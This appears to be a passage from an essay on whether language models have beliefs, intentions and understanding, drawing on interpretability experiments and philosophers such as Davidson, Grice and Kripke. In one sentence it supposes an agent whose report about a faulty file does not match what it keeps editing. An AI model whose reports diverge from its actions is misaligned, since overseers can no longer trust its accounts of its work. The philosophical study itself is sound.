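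Hanna and Ameisen found patterns of activity inside the models, called features, that stand for particular concepts. Some stood for "accountant" before the model had written "an". When they switched such features off, models did worse on sentences that needed "an". When they multiplied the features' activity by five where a model had failed, it did much better. Does a model that completes the sentence correctly believe that someone who handles financial records is an accountant?

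An interpretationist will say that the model has the belief if attributing it predicts what the model does in a wide range of circumstances. The belief would explain why the model writes "an", and it predicts that the model will name the right job if asked, but one sentence isn't a wide range of circumstances. Some of the smaller models could also work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog". An interpretationist can call this a slip, since people who can count also make grammatical mistakes, but the more slips there are, the less the belief explains.

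A model that writes in many voices is harder for an interpretationist to deal with. If a prompt begins a speech by someone who thinks that accountants bake bread, the model may well continue it as that person would. Actors also say things they don't believe, but we can find out what an actor believes by watching what he does after the play. Agents that work for hours provide more evidence of this kind than chatbots do. If an agent reports that a fault is in one file but keeps editing another, we have some reason to doubt that it believes its report.

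Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside the model for a representation that marks claims as true or false. They propose four conditions, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right about things the model ought to know.
- **Coherence.** If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a claim makes no difference.
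- **Uniformity.** It works in the same way for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- **Use.** The model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, in producing its output.

A probe's accuracy alone can be misleading. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined a probe that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. On one set of common facts, its accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when they included sentences containing "not". The probe had apparently detected a feature that happened to correlate with truth in the original sentences.

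Hanna and Ameisen's interventions are good evidence that models use the "accountant" features. But these features stand for a word or concept and don't mark any claim as true, so they don't amount to a belief on Herrmann and Levinstein's account. The 2026 experiments by Steele and colleagues come closer to showing belief, because the models' answers depended on an internal distinction between what Anna believes about a cup's colour and what colour it really is. But the cup's real colour was only the colour given in the passage. A model could keep track of that without believing anything about an actual cup, just as a reader can follow a novel without believing it.

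Davidson would set a higher standard, since he held that a believer must understand that it can be wrong. Writing "an accountant" is no evidence of that understanding. More relevant evidence would be a chatbot withdrawing its claim that a boulder in a photograph is a cow when a user objects, but keeping a correct claim when a user wrongly objects. Yet Davidson never established that having a belief requires this understanding, and anyone who thinks his standard is too high for dogs and infants can't fairly use it to deny that models have beliefs.

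### A rhyme chosen in advance

The best-known evidence that language models have something like intentions comes from a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic, which makes Claude, expected to find that the model wrote such lines word by word without much forethought, which *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls improvisation. A model that plans would instead choose "rabbit" first and then write a line that leads up to it. Both processes could produce the same couplet, so researchers have to examine the model's internal activity to tell which one occurred.

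In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the year before, writes rhyming couplets. They found that features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", were active at the end of the first line, before the model had begun the second. When they suppressed the features for the planned word and injected features for a different one, the model ended the line differently and changed the words leading up to the ending to fit. The same intervention at other points in the text had no effect. This suggests that the model was planning the line rather than improvising it, since changing these features before an improvised line began shouldn't have reshaped the whole line.

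It is less clear how common such planning is. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models on 985 opening lines. The larger models found a rhyme more than half the time and often identified it early, but there was little sign that it shaped the words in between. By contrast, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning in 23 models that anyone can download, and reports that changing their activations altered both the planned word and the words before it.

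The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Pushing a model towards a word tests whether it can build a line around that word, not whether it would do so unaided. Hanna and Ameisen also found some planning of this kind when they pushed models towards particular words in prose.

Claude planned its rhyme, by a reasonable definition. For Hanna and Ameisen, planning requires an internal representation that causes the model both to produce a particular word later and to write something beforehand that prepares for it. This excludes a program that prints the even numbers in order. Its later output is predictable, but it doesn't use a later number to choose an earlier one.

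An intention usually survives interruption. If a poet intends to end a line with "rabbit" and a friend inserts three awkward words, she will try to get back to it. She may also give up on "rabbit" because she cares more about making the couplet funny. An experimenter could force unexpected words into the middle of Claude's line and see whether it still found a way to end with "rabbit". If it did so across many lines, an interpretationist would have good reason to attribute a modest, short-lived intention to it. Davidson would still object that something without beliefs can't intend anything.

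None of this would show a communicative intention, which in Grice's sense has to be directed at a hearer. The plan concerns which word ends a line, and nothing in the experiment shows that the model represented a reader. People can also plan rhymes without addressing anyone else, as in a private diary.

An experiment on communicative intentions would have to test whether a model takes account of what its reader will recognise. Suppose a model has to write two notes to Leila before her meeting. One should openly warn her about spilling coffee, and the other should get her to leave her cup behind without realising that she is being warned. If both notes were suitable, the model would have shown that it could take account of whether Leila would recognise its aim.

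Researchers could then look for an internal representation of whether Leila will recognise the warning, and alter that representation. If the model then gave a covert warning instead of an open one, that would be much closer to what Grice had in mind than any rhyme.

### What "understanding" might mean

A model might understand what people write to it even if it has no communicative intentions. Much of the dispute arises because people use "understanding" to mean different things, including a grasp of how words relate to each other, a connection to what words stand for, and a grasp of what a speaker intends to convey.

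Language models almost certainly capture relations between words. Grindrod cites a 2013 finding by researchers who represented words as points in a space with many dimensions, using only how the words were distributed in text. The step from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", though nobody had programmed in anything about sex or royalty. Lederman and Mahowald report Piantadosi and Hill's view that meaning consists in relations among concepts, and that a system that captures those relations can therefore use words meaningfully without ever perceiving anything.

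Grindrod also gives the best argument that this isn't enough. If researchers trained a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose words didn't stand for anything, it would probably still learn which words go together and write convincing new text. It would have mastered the relations between the words, although there was nothing to understand. So grasping these relations is at most part of understanding a language, though it may be a large part for words such as "cousin" and "widow".

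People disagree more about whether a model's words refer to things in the world. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that a model's input is more than strings of symbols, because the words have histories that link them to what they stand for. Most people who talk about Shakespeare are connected to him only through such a history, by way of teachers and books. Ostertag (2025) questions whether a word's history can make it refer to something in this way.

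One reason for doubt is that, on the philosopher Saul Kripke's account of names, a speaker must also intend to use a name for the same person as the people she learned it from did. A woman who calls her dog Castro doesn't have that intention, so she isn't referring to the Cuban leader when she calls the dog. If models have no intentions, it is unclear what would make the names they use refer to the people in their training text. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* adds that training uses people's sentences only as data about which words follow which, much as someone might count the "and"s in a philosophy book without regard to its meaning. The paper supports this partly with ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak evidence.

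But even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a word's connection to the world doesn't guarantee much understanding. In another example from *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, someone overhears a conversation about Botticelli and thinks Botticelli is a kind of pasta. He can still truthfully report that they were talking about Botticelli, and his report refers to the painter, even though he hardly understood the conversation.

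Grasping what a speaker means is the kind of understanding most closely related to theory of mind. In an influential 2020 paper, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. As Lederman and Mahowald explain, Bender and Koller argued that models can't learn these intentions from text, partly because models can't perceive the things speakers talk about.

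The best reply is that text also records how people respond to a speaker, which can show what the speaker meant. If hundreds of characters in novels respond to "It's cold in here" by closing a window, that is evidence that the speaker wanted it closed. Recent models' success with hints and irony suggests that they have learned a good deal from such evidence.

A sceptic could fairly object that the models pass tests with familiar hints only because they have learned which responses usually follow which remarks. The objection is much weaker for tests with a new verb like "gus", whose meaning changes with what Tom knows. If a model interpreted Tom correctly in many such pairs of stories, it would be reasonable to say that it understood his point. It could understand him without intending to communicate anything, as an eavesdropper does when she works out what Tom is telling Priya.
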